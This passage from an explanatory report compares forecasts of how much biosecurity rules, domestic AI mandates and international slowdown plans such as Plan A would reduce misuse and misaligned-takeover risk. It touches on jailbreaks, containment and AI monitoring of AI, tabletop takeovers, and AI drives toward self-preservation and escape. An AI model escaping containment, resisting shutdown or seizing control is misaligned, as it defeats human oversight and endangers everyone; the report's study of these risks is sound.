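This is consistent with Christiano's figure of a tenfold reduction, since he expected voluntary commitments to fall short and assumed that governments would act. But it suggests that governments would have to achieve most of that reduction.

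The policy did work in one respect. Karnofsky thinks that without it, or something very like it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) for requests about chemical and biological weapons. That target was ambitious but achievable. However, he saw no plausible way to protect the most capable future models from state-backed thieves within the two years he thought the company might have, short of stopping development, perhaps for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. The policy's pressure produced results when engineers could see roughly how to meet the demand, as they could for misuse by people with modest resources.

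### The numbers on biological misuse

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) gives the clearest estimate of what rules could do about misuse. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. More than half of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

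The participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability, and again assuming that certain protections were in place.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
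| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with the protections | 0.4% |

The proposal combined several protections. Developers would have to keep the most capable models' weights private and guard against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

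The protections cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points, or 68%. That removes about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 1.5% and the 0.4% but not the 1.25%, so a reader could easily miscalculate the reduction as 73%.

This estimate measures leverage more directly than most, because the same experts judged the same scenario with and without a defined set of rules. The measures also use methods that people already understand. An attacker who gets good advice from a chatbot still needs genetic material, and a supplier can refuse the order without knowing how the chatbot works. The refusal would be just as useful if a misaligned AI had placed the order. The experts expected a considerably larger reduction from their package than the 40% cut in misuse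 assumed for the licensing law in the model that divides risk into shares.

However, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is a much smaller disaster than an AI catastrophe, and the same rules might be less effective against a state with its own laboratories. The size of the danger is also uncertain. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional estimate was right, the annual risk had already risen to about 1.5%.

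Later forecasts don't support this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 forecasters, which the institute began after o3 passed the test. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different people, but it suggests that forecasters may react more strongly to a hypothetical ability than to news that a model has it.

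The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of a laboratory trial. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in building a virus, some using only the internet and others also using AI models. Developers or researchers had removed the biological safeguards from some of the models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three main tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group did, a difference that chance could easily explain. After hearing this, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 0.2%.

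The trial used models from the summer of 2025, and much better ones have appeared since. The forecasters said their median forecast would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Even then, rules that removed all the extra risk would lower the yearly risk by only about half a percentage point, compared with 0.85 points in the influenza scenario. These results weaken the absolute figure more than they weaken the case for high relative leverage.

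### Models that anyone can download

The estimate of 0.4% depends on the model's weights staying private. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for repeated attempts and improve its safeguards after an attack. Once people can download the weights, they can retrain the model to remove its refusals and run it where nobody is watching, and the developer can't recall the copies. Models may also become more dangerous after release as users improve them, which worried the commenter in the discussion with Christiano.

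Suppose a rule keeps the annual risk at 0.4% until an equally capable model can be downloaded, after which the risk returns to 1.25%. Over five years, the chance of an epidemic would be about 2.0% if the rule held throughout and 6.1% without it. If a downloadable model appeared after one year, the chance would be 5.3%, and the rule would have achieved only a fifth of the possible reduction. This example exaggerates the loss, since suppliers would still screen orders for genetic material. The experts estimated the effect of the whole package, so their figures can't show how much of the benefit would remain.

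Christiano proposed to solve the problem by making precautions depend on what a model can do, regardless of who built it or how they plan to release it. A developer could then publish the weights of a harmless model but not of one that helped people make weapons. Every country with capable developers would have to apply the rule, and he imagined the rest of the world using export controls against those that refused. Preventing even misuse, the danger that domestic law handles best, would therefore depend partly on international agreement, no matter how hard alignment is.

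### Why someone who thinks alignment is easy might still doubt regulation

People who believe alignment is easy expect a rule to be more workable, but they also see less risk for it to reduce. Marek expected the licensing law to remove 37% of the risk, which is 3.7 percentage points if the risk is 10% and 0.37 points if it is 1%, while the law costs companies and taxpayers the same amount in both cases.

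An optimist may also expect companies to solve the problem without being told to. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, so a developer has a commercial reason to fix that fault if the fix is cheap. This argument is strongest for faults that customers notice and weak for rare disasters that mostly harm other people, since the developer would bear only a fraction of the losses.

Another danger is writing rules too early. Karnofsky's experience supports this point, though he is no optimist about alignment and thinks nobody knows how large the risk from superintelligent systems is or how to reduce it. He now worries that Anthropic's early emphasis on protecting model weights drew effort away from dull, general security improvements. The company needed more than two years to rewrite a policy it fully controlled, and a legislature could easily take longer to correct a statute.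 A pause can look wasteful for a similar reason. If researchers learn how to make models safe mainly by building and studying new ones, stopping development also stops much of that learning.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as transformative, but they expect its effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what models can do. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Someone who shares this view might care less about which models get a licence than about whether hospitals, power companies and governments can withstand and recover from an attack.

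Kapoor and colleagues also call for serious reform of institutions, so this is not an argument against government action. Checking orders for synthetic DNA, for example, is a resilience measure that needs a law. But it places no duty on AI developers, so it isn't the kind of mandate that Ana and Marek disagree about. Part of the large reduction that the biosecurity experts expected therefore came from regulating people other than AI developers.

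## How far do named experts think strong policy would cut the risk?

The biosecurity experts judged the same danger with and without a set of rules. Few people have done this for takeover risk, and those who have compare broad plans rather than individual laws. The most detailed estimates come from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose risk figures Gan used.

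### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes five levels of effort, from a world that takes misaligned AI very seriously to one that mostly ignores it.

| Plan | Who acts | Time gained for safety work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while capabilities rise slowly |
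| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Secure a lead and use it for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Spend its lead on safety, then hand over quickly to AIs |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little or none | Use limited computing power to prepare for a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Try to create the political will for something better |

Handing over means letting AI systems run AI research and make the main decisions about it. Greenblatt expects this to happen under most of the plans, so the outcome depends on how trustworthy the systems are by then.

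He put takeover risk at 7% under Plan A, 45% under Plan D (which is close to the present situation) and 75% under Plan E. By his estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 38 percentage points, or 84%.

Moving from Plan E to Plan D would cut the risk by 30 points without any government action, because Plan D adds a small team with limited computing power. Plan A is much safer, but Greenblatt also considered how likely each plan is and concluded that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D.

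### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors published a detailed version of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it by ten years. The authors present this as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would also make AI companies more open about their research and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

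In the timeline Hamamoto (2026) gives in *What Is AI 2040?*, the two countries declare the locations of their AI chips in 2029 and admit each other's inspectors. They stop all new training while they install devices that can check what the chips are doing, but existing models keep running. Research restarts in 2030, and almost all of it is public. By 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the countries pause again.

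They then use these expert-level systems to work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that safety at this stage depends mostly on containment. The systems run in guarded data centres with connections too slow for a model to copy itself out, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. These measures wouldn't contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes first. In 2040, once researchers are confident in their alignment methods, regulators allow a careful move to superintelligence.

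Plan A is partly a halt and partly a mandate, because it has two temporary halts and, between them, each country regulates its own companies while the others watch. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, says he thinks the plan's most likely way to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, especially in the early years. Ana expects the same mistake from the licensing office. Plan A gives regulators longer to learn and lets outsiders check their decisions, but regulators still have to judge which systems are safe.

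The scenario also describes the alternatives, and it changes some of Greenblatt's earlier definitions. Plan D is still a race, and in Plan C the leading company still uses part of its lead to work on safety. In Plan B, however, the United States sabotages China's AI programme to gain time. A new Plan S stops frontier development indefinitely, which is close to what MIRI wants. The authors sympathise with Plan S but think it would be harder to agree on and less stable.

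Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S because he thinks alignment is harder than Plan A assumes. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that people who use AIs for alignment research would probably settle on wrong answers. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A, since it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. He gives no numerical estimate for either plan.

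### Why Greenblatt's estimate changed

Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A to a reported 19%, while his figure for Plan D is still 45%.

| Greenblatt's estimates | Risk under Plan D | Risk under Plan A | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 45% | 7% | 38 points | 84% |
| 2026, as reported | 45% | 19% | 26 points | 58% |

He may now think alignment is harder, but that should also have raised his estimate for Plan D. In the time model, a roughly fourfold increase in the time that alignment needs would raise the risk from 7% to 19% under Plan A and from 45% to about 68% under Plan D.

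A more likely reason is that Greenblatt now assumes governments would carry out Plan A less well. That would raise the risk under Plan A without changing it under Plan D, which matches his revised estimates. The original 7% estimate reportedly requires a nearly ideal Plan A. This explanation is an inference. Two changes could instead have cancelled out under Plan D, for example if he had come to think that alignment is harder but that companies are more careful.

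If the inference is right, the quality of the agreement alone accounts for 12 percentage points. Two experts with the same beliefs about alignment could differ by that much because one assumed better inspectors. But Greenblatt thinks the plan would still work fairly well if carried out imperfectly. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that verification and very strong transparency would be enough "to go pretty far".

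### Lifland's comparison of the plans

Eli Lifland, another author, estimated the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover under each plan, assuming that somebody attempts that plan from early 2029. He also added a Plan C+, in which the US government buys time through domestic regulation and measures such as export controls. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, which Hamamoto reproduces, but he is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. The table below converts his figures into takeover risks. Its second column gives the time between AI that automates coding and AI capable of a takeover.

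| Plan | Time between the two stages | Takeover risk | Reduction compared with Plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 47 points (63%) |
| B: sabotage of China's programme | 2–3 years | 50% | 25 points (33%) |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 20 points (27%) |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 15 points (20%) |
| D: race | 1 year | 75% | |

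Lifland and Greenblatt nearly agree on how much Plan A would cut the risk in relative terms, by 63% for Lifland and 58% on Greenblatt's revised figures. The absolute reductions are 47 and 26 percentage points. They differ mostly because Lifland starts from a higher risk, as he thinks a race is much more dangerous. His pessimism about a race doesn't make him expect proportionally less from an international agreement.

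The time model reproduces most of Lifland's estimates if careful safety work needs a median of two years. It gives a risk of 60% for Plan C, 55% for Plan C+, between 43% and 50% for Plan B, and 32% for Plan A. Its figure for Plan D is 62%, 13 points lower than Lifland's. On this reading, Plans A, B, C+ and C differ mainly in how much time they provide, while Plan D is worse than Plan C because companies take less care. Lifland may not have reasoned this way, and a curve with one adjustable number can easily fit a handful of guesses.

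### Kokotajlo's one in six or seven

Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt Plan A, and compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. If the race continues, he thinks loss of control is more likely than not. These outcomes differ slightly, but if they are close enough to compare, Plan A would lower the risk by at least 35 percentage points, or more than two thirds, by his estimates.

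He expects this much from a slowdown because of how hard he thinks alignment is. He thinks it absurd that researchers could solve the problem in three months, and he doubts that human researchers alone could do it in ten years. But he finds it plausible that a billion honest AIs, as capable as human researchers and a hundred times as fast, could do it in a few years. His estimate therefore depends on getting trustworthy help from AIs that are not yet superintelligent, the step MacAskill and Bensinger argued about.

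The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 tabletop exercises in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Around ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A, and these went much better on average. In roughly two of those ten, however, the players restricted computing power without making research transparent. Too few people could work with advanced AIs, so alignment research made hardly any progress in several years. A new US administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over.

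These exercises can help planners notice how an agreement might go wrong, but they provide little evidence about how hard alignment is, because the person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned.

### From effect to expected leverage

All these estimates assume that somebody carries out the plan. A plan's expected leverage is its reduction in risk multiplied by its chance of adoption. Five of the authors gave odds of adoption for each plan, and the next table multiplies Lifland's estimated reductions by the lowest and highest of those odds.

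| Plan | Authors' odds of adoption | Reduction compared with Plan D | Expected leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3–15% | 47 points | 1.4–7.1 points |
| B | 8–15% | 25 points | 2.0–3.8 points |
| C+ | 8–25% | 20 points | 1.6–5.0 points |
| C | 10–20% | 15 points | 1.5–3.0 points |

Plan A would reduce the risk about three times as much as Plan C, but the ranges for their expected leverage overlap because Plan A is less likely to happen. The authors think Plan D is the most likely outcome, at 25–50%. They gave no separate odds for Plan S, a full halt, and Lifland gave no takeover risk for it, so it can't be placed in this table.

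80,000 Hours reports slightly higher odds, 5–20%, that Plan A "or something like it" will be adopted. With Greenblatt's revised reduction of 26 points, that gives an expected reduction of 1.3 to 5.2 points. These odds can change quickly. By August, according to Lawfare, Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. He told the interviewer he was greatly encouraged by a petition in which 1,000 AI company employees said governments should be able to slow AI development.

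The table also makes Plan A look more effective by comparing it only with Plan D. If governments don't adopt Plan A, they might still adopt Plan B or C+, and the leading company might follow Plan C. Weighting these plans by the midpoints of the authors' odds gives an average risk of about 65% without Plan A. Compared with that, Plan A lowers the risk by 37 points instead of 47.

### How much of this could a mandate achieve?

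Each plan combines laws, company effort and extra time, so none of these figures isolates the effect of a reporting or licensing rule. The closest is Lifland's comparison of Plans C and C+, in which domestic regulation and measures such as export controls lower the risk from 60% to 55%, a relative reduction of 8%, and add about five months. A law that required reports without slowing anyone down would not add those months.

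A mandate might instead make careless companies behave more like the leading company in Plan C. Lifland's gap between Plans D and C suggests that this could be worth up to 15 points. But according to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, imagine a Plan C company that has a lead of one to twelve months and leaders who are willing to make large sacrifices to slow down for several months. Even a law that requires companies to test their models can't easily make their leaders use a short lead wisely.

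Greenblatt and Larsen add that a misaligned takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" even then. That fits Lifland's 60% better than Greenblatt's own figures, since Greenblatt gives only 45% even for Plan D, which is worse. He may have meant that takeover is the most likely of several outcomes, though still below 50%, or the phrase may reflect Larsen's view more than his.

In the scenario, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, a mandate of the kind Ana and Marek disagree about, and companies keep racing. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the law matters but doesn't really change the situation. He expects little from it because the race would continue, but the race worries him so much partly because he thinks alignment takes years.

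He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies seriously before it approached China. One rule he favours would make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances, and that China would take an American offer more seriously after seeing the United States make real sacrifices. On Lifland's figures, moving from Plan C+ to Plan A lowers the risk by another 27 points. If domestic regulation raised the chance of that move by 20 percentage points, it would indirectly lower the risk by 5.4 points, about as much as it would directly.

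Some of the difference between the plans may also come from the circumstances in which people would adopt them. The United States and China are more likely to reach an agreement after clear warnings of danger, and those warnings would probably make companies more careful even without an agreement, so the gap between Plans A and D would overstate what the agreement itself achieves. The gap could instead understate the agreement's effect if governments acted only once the situation had become desperate.

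## Do surveys and forecasting panels show the pattern?

Greenblatt, Lifland and Kokotajlo worked on the same scenario, so their estimates can't show what AI experts in general believe. A survey could, but only if the same people estimated both how hard alignment is and how much a defined policy would change the risk. If the pattern holds, those who think alignment is hardest should expect the smallest relative reductions from a mandate.

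### What a direct test would need

The question "How hard is alignment?" is too vague because people may have different parts of the problem in mind. A better question would ask how many years of work they think alignment needs. The policy question should say what the law requires and how well officials enforce it, then ask people to estimate the risk with and without the law. Asking which kind of catastrophe is most likely would not be a substitute, since Ana and Ines agreed about misalignment's share of the risk but expected very different results from licensing.

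A stronger design would collect four estimates from each person, covering the risk with and without the law if alignment is easy and if it is hard. Someone might estimate 5% with the law and 10% without it if alignment is easy, and 55% and 60% if it is hard. The law lowers the risk by 5 percentage points in both cases, but it removes half of the risk in the first and only 8% in the second. Such answers would show that the person's view of the law depends on alignment difficulty, regardless of other disagreements among respondents.

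The survey would also need about 85 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between the two beliefs at the usual 5% significance level. With only 22 participants, the observed correlation would have to exceed about 0.42 to be significant at that level.

None of the studies below reports such a comparison. Each has part of the evidence, and one comes fairly close.

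### The same people on alignment and on policy

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued with each other.

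By the end of the study, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The study's definition covers human extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not mass deaths from which humanity recovers.

Participants estimated how likely various events were by 2030 and the risk of catastrophe if each one happened. The researchers used these answers and each person's overall risk estimate to calculate the risk if the event did not happen. The next table gives the group medians for five policies and for a solution to alignment, with relative differences calculated from those medians.

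| Event by 2030 | Concerned: risk with it, and without | Relative difference | Sceptics: risk with it, and without | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government requires testing before deployment | 21%, 21% | None | 0.10%, 0.10% | None |
| At least 4 of 12 US policy ideas in force | 20%, 22.9% | 13% | 0.10%, 0.10% | None |
| At least 5 of the 12 in force | 18%, 27.8% | 35% | 0.10%, 0.14% | 29% |
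| International AI safety body that includes the US and China | 17%, 22.2% | 23% | 0.10%, 0.12% | 17% |
| Enforced international pause of at least six months | 9%, 21.8% | 59% | 0.09%, 0.10% | 10% |
| Theoretical solution to alignment | 2%, 23.8% | 92% | 0.10%, 0.10% | None |

The twelve ideas come from a list by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The questions didn't specify which four or five the government would adopt, so participants may have imagined quite different laws.

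The concerned group's answers partly fit the reasoning about hard alignment. Their median risk estimate falls almost to zero if somebody finds a theoretical solution and by more than half if a pause is enforced, but it doesn't change with a testing requirement. They still see some value in domestic policy. Five of Muehlhauser's ideas are associated with about a third less risk, and every concerned participant would worry less if the government adopted four.

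The comparison between the groups goes against the claim. The sceptics should expect larger relative reductions from policy than the concerned group, but their figures are the same or smaller in every row. They also attribute a larger share of the danger to misuse, which under the shares model should make rules look more useful to them. The sceptics' median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 0.03% through human misuse of AI, 0.02% through an AI that intends it and 0.01% through an AI that causes it unintentionally. The concerned group's medians were 0.5%, 12% and 3%. Misuse therefore makes up roughly half of the extinction risk that the sceptics see, but only about 3% of the risk that the concerned group sees.

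This is weak evidence because the sceptics' risk estimates are so small. Their 29% reduction is a difference of 0.04 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand and has ten minutes to make the forecast may not work out whether a law would lower it slightly. Many of the sceptics' zeros could mean that they thought the risk was too small to be worth adjusting, not that they expected the policy to fail.

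The two groups also gave the same median answer to the question closest to alignment difficulty, a 5% chance of a theoretical solution by 2030. Experts chosen by the concerned group would have judged whether a solution had arrived, and the sceptics put little trust in those experts. The groups disagreed about whether humanity needs to solve alignment in order to survive. The sceptics argued that killing everyone is hard, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that people would react to early signs of danger. Some of them also expected researchers to solve alignment eventually. A survey that asked only how hard alignment is could therefore miss the disagreement about survival.

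### Why a conditional forecast is not a measure of leverage

Participants were asked for the risk "conditional on" a policy, and Rosenberg and colleagues think most of them imagined a world in which the policy had been adopted. Such an answer reflects both the policy's effect and whatever led governments to adopt it. This may also distort the comparison of Plans A and D.

The figures for the pause probably make it look more useful than it is. In the time model, lowering the chance of failure from 21.8% to 9% takes about 3.6 times as much time as researchers would otherwise have. A six-month pause would provide that only if they otherwise had about ten weeks. But the median concerned participant didn't expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2045. The concerned participants more likely took an enforced pause as a sign that governments would later do much more.

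Some of the forecasts were also unstable. The median sceptic gave a 15% chance that at least four of Muehlhauser's ideas would be in force by 2030, but a 50% chance that at least five would be. These answers are inconsistent if the two questions are about the same thing, because any government that adopts five has also adopted four. The wording differed slightly, and participants spent about ten minutes on the first question and an hour on the second. The concerned group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe after two increasingly destructive AI disasters also changed, from 37% when they had ten minutes to 17% when they had an hour.

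Rosenberg and colleagues have published their data, so somebody could check whether the people who thought an alignment solution least likely also expected the least from policy. With 22 participants, only a strong correlation would be distinguishable from chance.

### Questions that combine alignment with politics

A second study from the same institute comes close to the right question but does not address it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about which events would change their minds about the risk, and turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters and small groups of concerned experts then said how much some of these events would change their estimates of AI-related extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the human population below 5,000. The experts started from an average of 17%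 and the superforecasters from 0.25%.

In one question, forecasters considered a scenario in which nobody had built an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was both highly capable and apparently aligned by 2070. On average, the six experts who answered would multiply their estimate of the risk by 1.5, while the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI of any kind, so their answers partly reflected how fast they expected AI to advance.

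Another question combined heavy spending on computing power, agreement among experts that alignment is very difficult, and too little political attention to AI safety. If all three conditions held, five experts would multiply their risk estimate by an average of 4.2, which would raise a risk of 17% to about 71%. The superforecasters would multiply theirs by only 1.3.

The 4.2 could come mainly from the difficulty of alignment, from political neglect, or from both. The survey could have separated them by including a second version of the same world with strong political attention. An estimate that stayed near 71% would have meant the experts thought politics can do little when alignment is very hard, while a fall to 30% would have meant they thought it can do a lot. Even this version would not specify what politicians did with their attention.

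The eight superforecasters also rated a question about success in aligning superintelligent systems and one about restrictions on computing power. McCaslin and colleagues measured how informative each answer would be, on a scale where 100% is as informative as learning whether AI will cause extinction. The alignment question scored 0.28% and the computing power question 0.13%. A question about AI systems that stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money scored 3.55%, though one person's answer accounted for much of that. These forecasters seem to be waiting for visible harm before changing their estimates much, and news about either alignment or regulation would change them very little.

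### Forecasts with and without a rule

In 2023 the forecasting company Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop with more direct questions about policy. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, and five or six answered a typical question. For several policies, participants estimated the chance of some later development if the government adopted the policy and if it didn't.

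The clearest results are about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself more capable and uses the new ability to improve itself again. Participants considered a limited form, in which an agent built on a language model improves the surrounding software that lets it act.

| US policy | Chance of self-improvement without it | With it | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop language models from calling themselves through developers' interfaces | 90% | 67% | 26% |
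| Do that and also ban the open release of powerful models | 90% | 60% | 33% |

The participants thought neither policy was likely by 2027, giving the first a 7% chance and the combination 5%. They expected limits on computing power to raise the chance of having more than ten leading AI developers in 2030 from 51% to 68%, which could make racing worse. The group that examined this still thought the limits would do more good than harm, because they would slow AI down.

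These forecasts give probabilities with and without a policy, as a test requires, but they don't give the probability of catastrophe. To calculate leverage from them, a person must also estimate how dangerous self-improvement is, which depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose somebody thinks catastrophe has a 20% chance if AI systems improve themselves and a 5% chance if they don't. The first policy then lowers the risk from 18.5% to about 15%, a relative reduction of 19%. If the same person comes to believe alignment is much harder and raises the 20% to 60%, the policy lowers the risk from 54.5% to 41.9%, a relative reduction of 23%.

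In this example, harder alignment makes the rule more valuable in both absolute and relative terms. The rule works by preventing a dangerous ability, so officials don't have to judge whether a self-improving system is aligned. A licensing law that relied on such judgements could show the opposite pattern. If a survey question mentioned only "regulation", some respondents would think of the first kind of rule and others of the second, and the two patterns could cancel out. The example assumes that the rule works as well as the forecasters expected even when the systems are badly misaligned, which somebody like Ana might doubt.

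### What people want and what they expect

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a larger sample of 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students, but did not ask about the effect of a policy. The respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and thought catastrophic risks were overstated. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives such as self-preservation and might escape control.

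In the question closest to policy, participants said when society should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. They also rated the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Those who wanted AGI soon gave the statement an average rating of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI. People who think AI is hard to control therefore tend to want it later, as MIRI's staff do.

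But a participant could want AGI delayed, or never built, and still think that every proposed law would fail. Responses to the statement about turning AI off are also only a rough guide to views on alignment, since someone might think that alignment is very hard but that a misaligned system would be easy to turn off.

The survey had a response rate of about 10%, and only about ten of the participants worked in AI safety. Many of the others had not thought much about the subject. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. If asked how much a licensing law would reduce misalignment risk, they might make up numbers on the spot.

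The AI Impacts survey is much larger, covering thousands of AI researchers. Roughly 40% of them put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%, according to Field. The survey also asks how hard the alignment problem is. If the same researchers also estimated the effect of a defined law, comparing the two sets of answers could test the pattern directly. The 40% figure can't replace the question about difficulty, because a researcher may give a high risk due to hard alignment, careless companies or misuse.

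In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people who knew about AI governance and so were more likely to have considered views. The 107 who replied described their overall plan for managing advanced AI, said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, and estimated the risk of existential catastrophe and when transformative AI would arrive.

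The survey collected views on risk and on policy from the same people, but comparing the two would not test the claim. Someone might think a licensing law would remove a fifth of the risk, yet oppose funding work on it because other donors already pay for it or because no legislature would pass it. Someone else might want to fund a weak reporting rule because it is cheap and could lead to something stronger. Their answers would show how they want to spend money, which depends on cost and the chance of success as well as on how much risk they think a policy would remove.

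### When the estimate already includes the policy

Most surveys ask for the overall risk, and a careful respondent will account for the laws they expect. Their answer therefore can't be used as an estimate of the risk without those laws.

In the adversarial collaboration, six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their risk estimates during the project, and three of them gave policy responses as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because coordination and a slowdown of AI research had come to seem more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after deciding that the European Union and the United States would probably adopt some regulation that meaningfully reduced the risk. Neither change requires a new belief about alignment. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that concerned participants often expected particular policies to change their estimates very little, even though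 a few had just changed their estimates substantially because of political attention to AI.

The effect can be large enough to reverse the pattern a survey is meant to detect. Suppose two experts agree that the risk is 30% without a certain law and 10% with it. The first thinks the law has a 90% chance of passing, and so gives an overall risk of 12%. The second thinks it has a 10% chance and gives 28%. A researcher who saw only the overall estimates might conclude that the second expert thinks alignment is harder.

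If the researcher then told both experts to assume that the law had passed, both would answer 10%. The first expert's estimate would fall by 2 percentage points and the second's by 18. The apparent pessimist would seem to value the law nine times as much, although both experts put its leverage at 20 points. To measure that leverage, the researcher also has to ask both experts for the risk if the law does not pass.

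The most recent large panel has the same difficulty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered questions between 19 May and 10 June. One question was how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The experts answered it for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

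| Median expert's estimate of AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some forecasters wrote that they expected warning events to bring protective mandates before any disaster could kill so many people. That expectation lowers their estimates, so the 10% already includes some of the benefit of future laws. Nobody can tell how much, because the forecasters weren't asked to estimate the risk if governments failed to respond.

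Other answers suggest that the panel expects both warnings and government action. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts thought such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. They also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

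Governments may act sooner than that. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as a restriction on release under the panel's definition, because the models had already been released. The forecasters who predicted a later date for a restriction argued that companies' own restraint would make state action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

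The difference between 10% and 2% compares two speeds of progress, and no reporting rule would turn rapid progress into slow progress, so the difference doesn't measure what policy can achieve either. But optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that one reason for the difference is that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. The time model includes only the extra research that a delay makes possible. If the panel is right, a delay also gives legislatures time to act, so it would have some value even to someone who thinks alignment research is making no progress.

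Participants in the Metaculus workshop had also expected laws to follow accidents. They put the chance of US limits on the computing power used for training by 2025 at 10% without a moderate AI catastrophe and 30% with one. They defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster alarming enough for a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly, and put the chance of one by 2030 at 80%.

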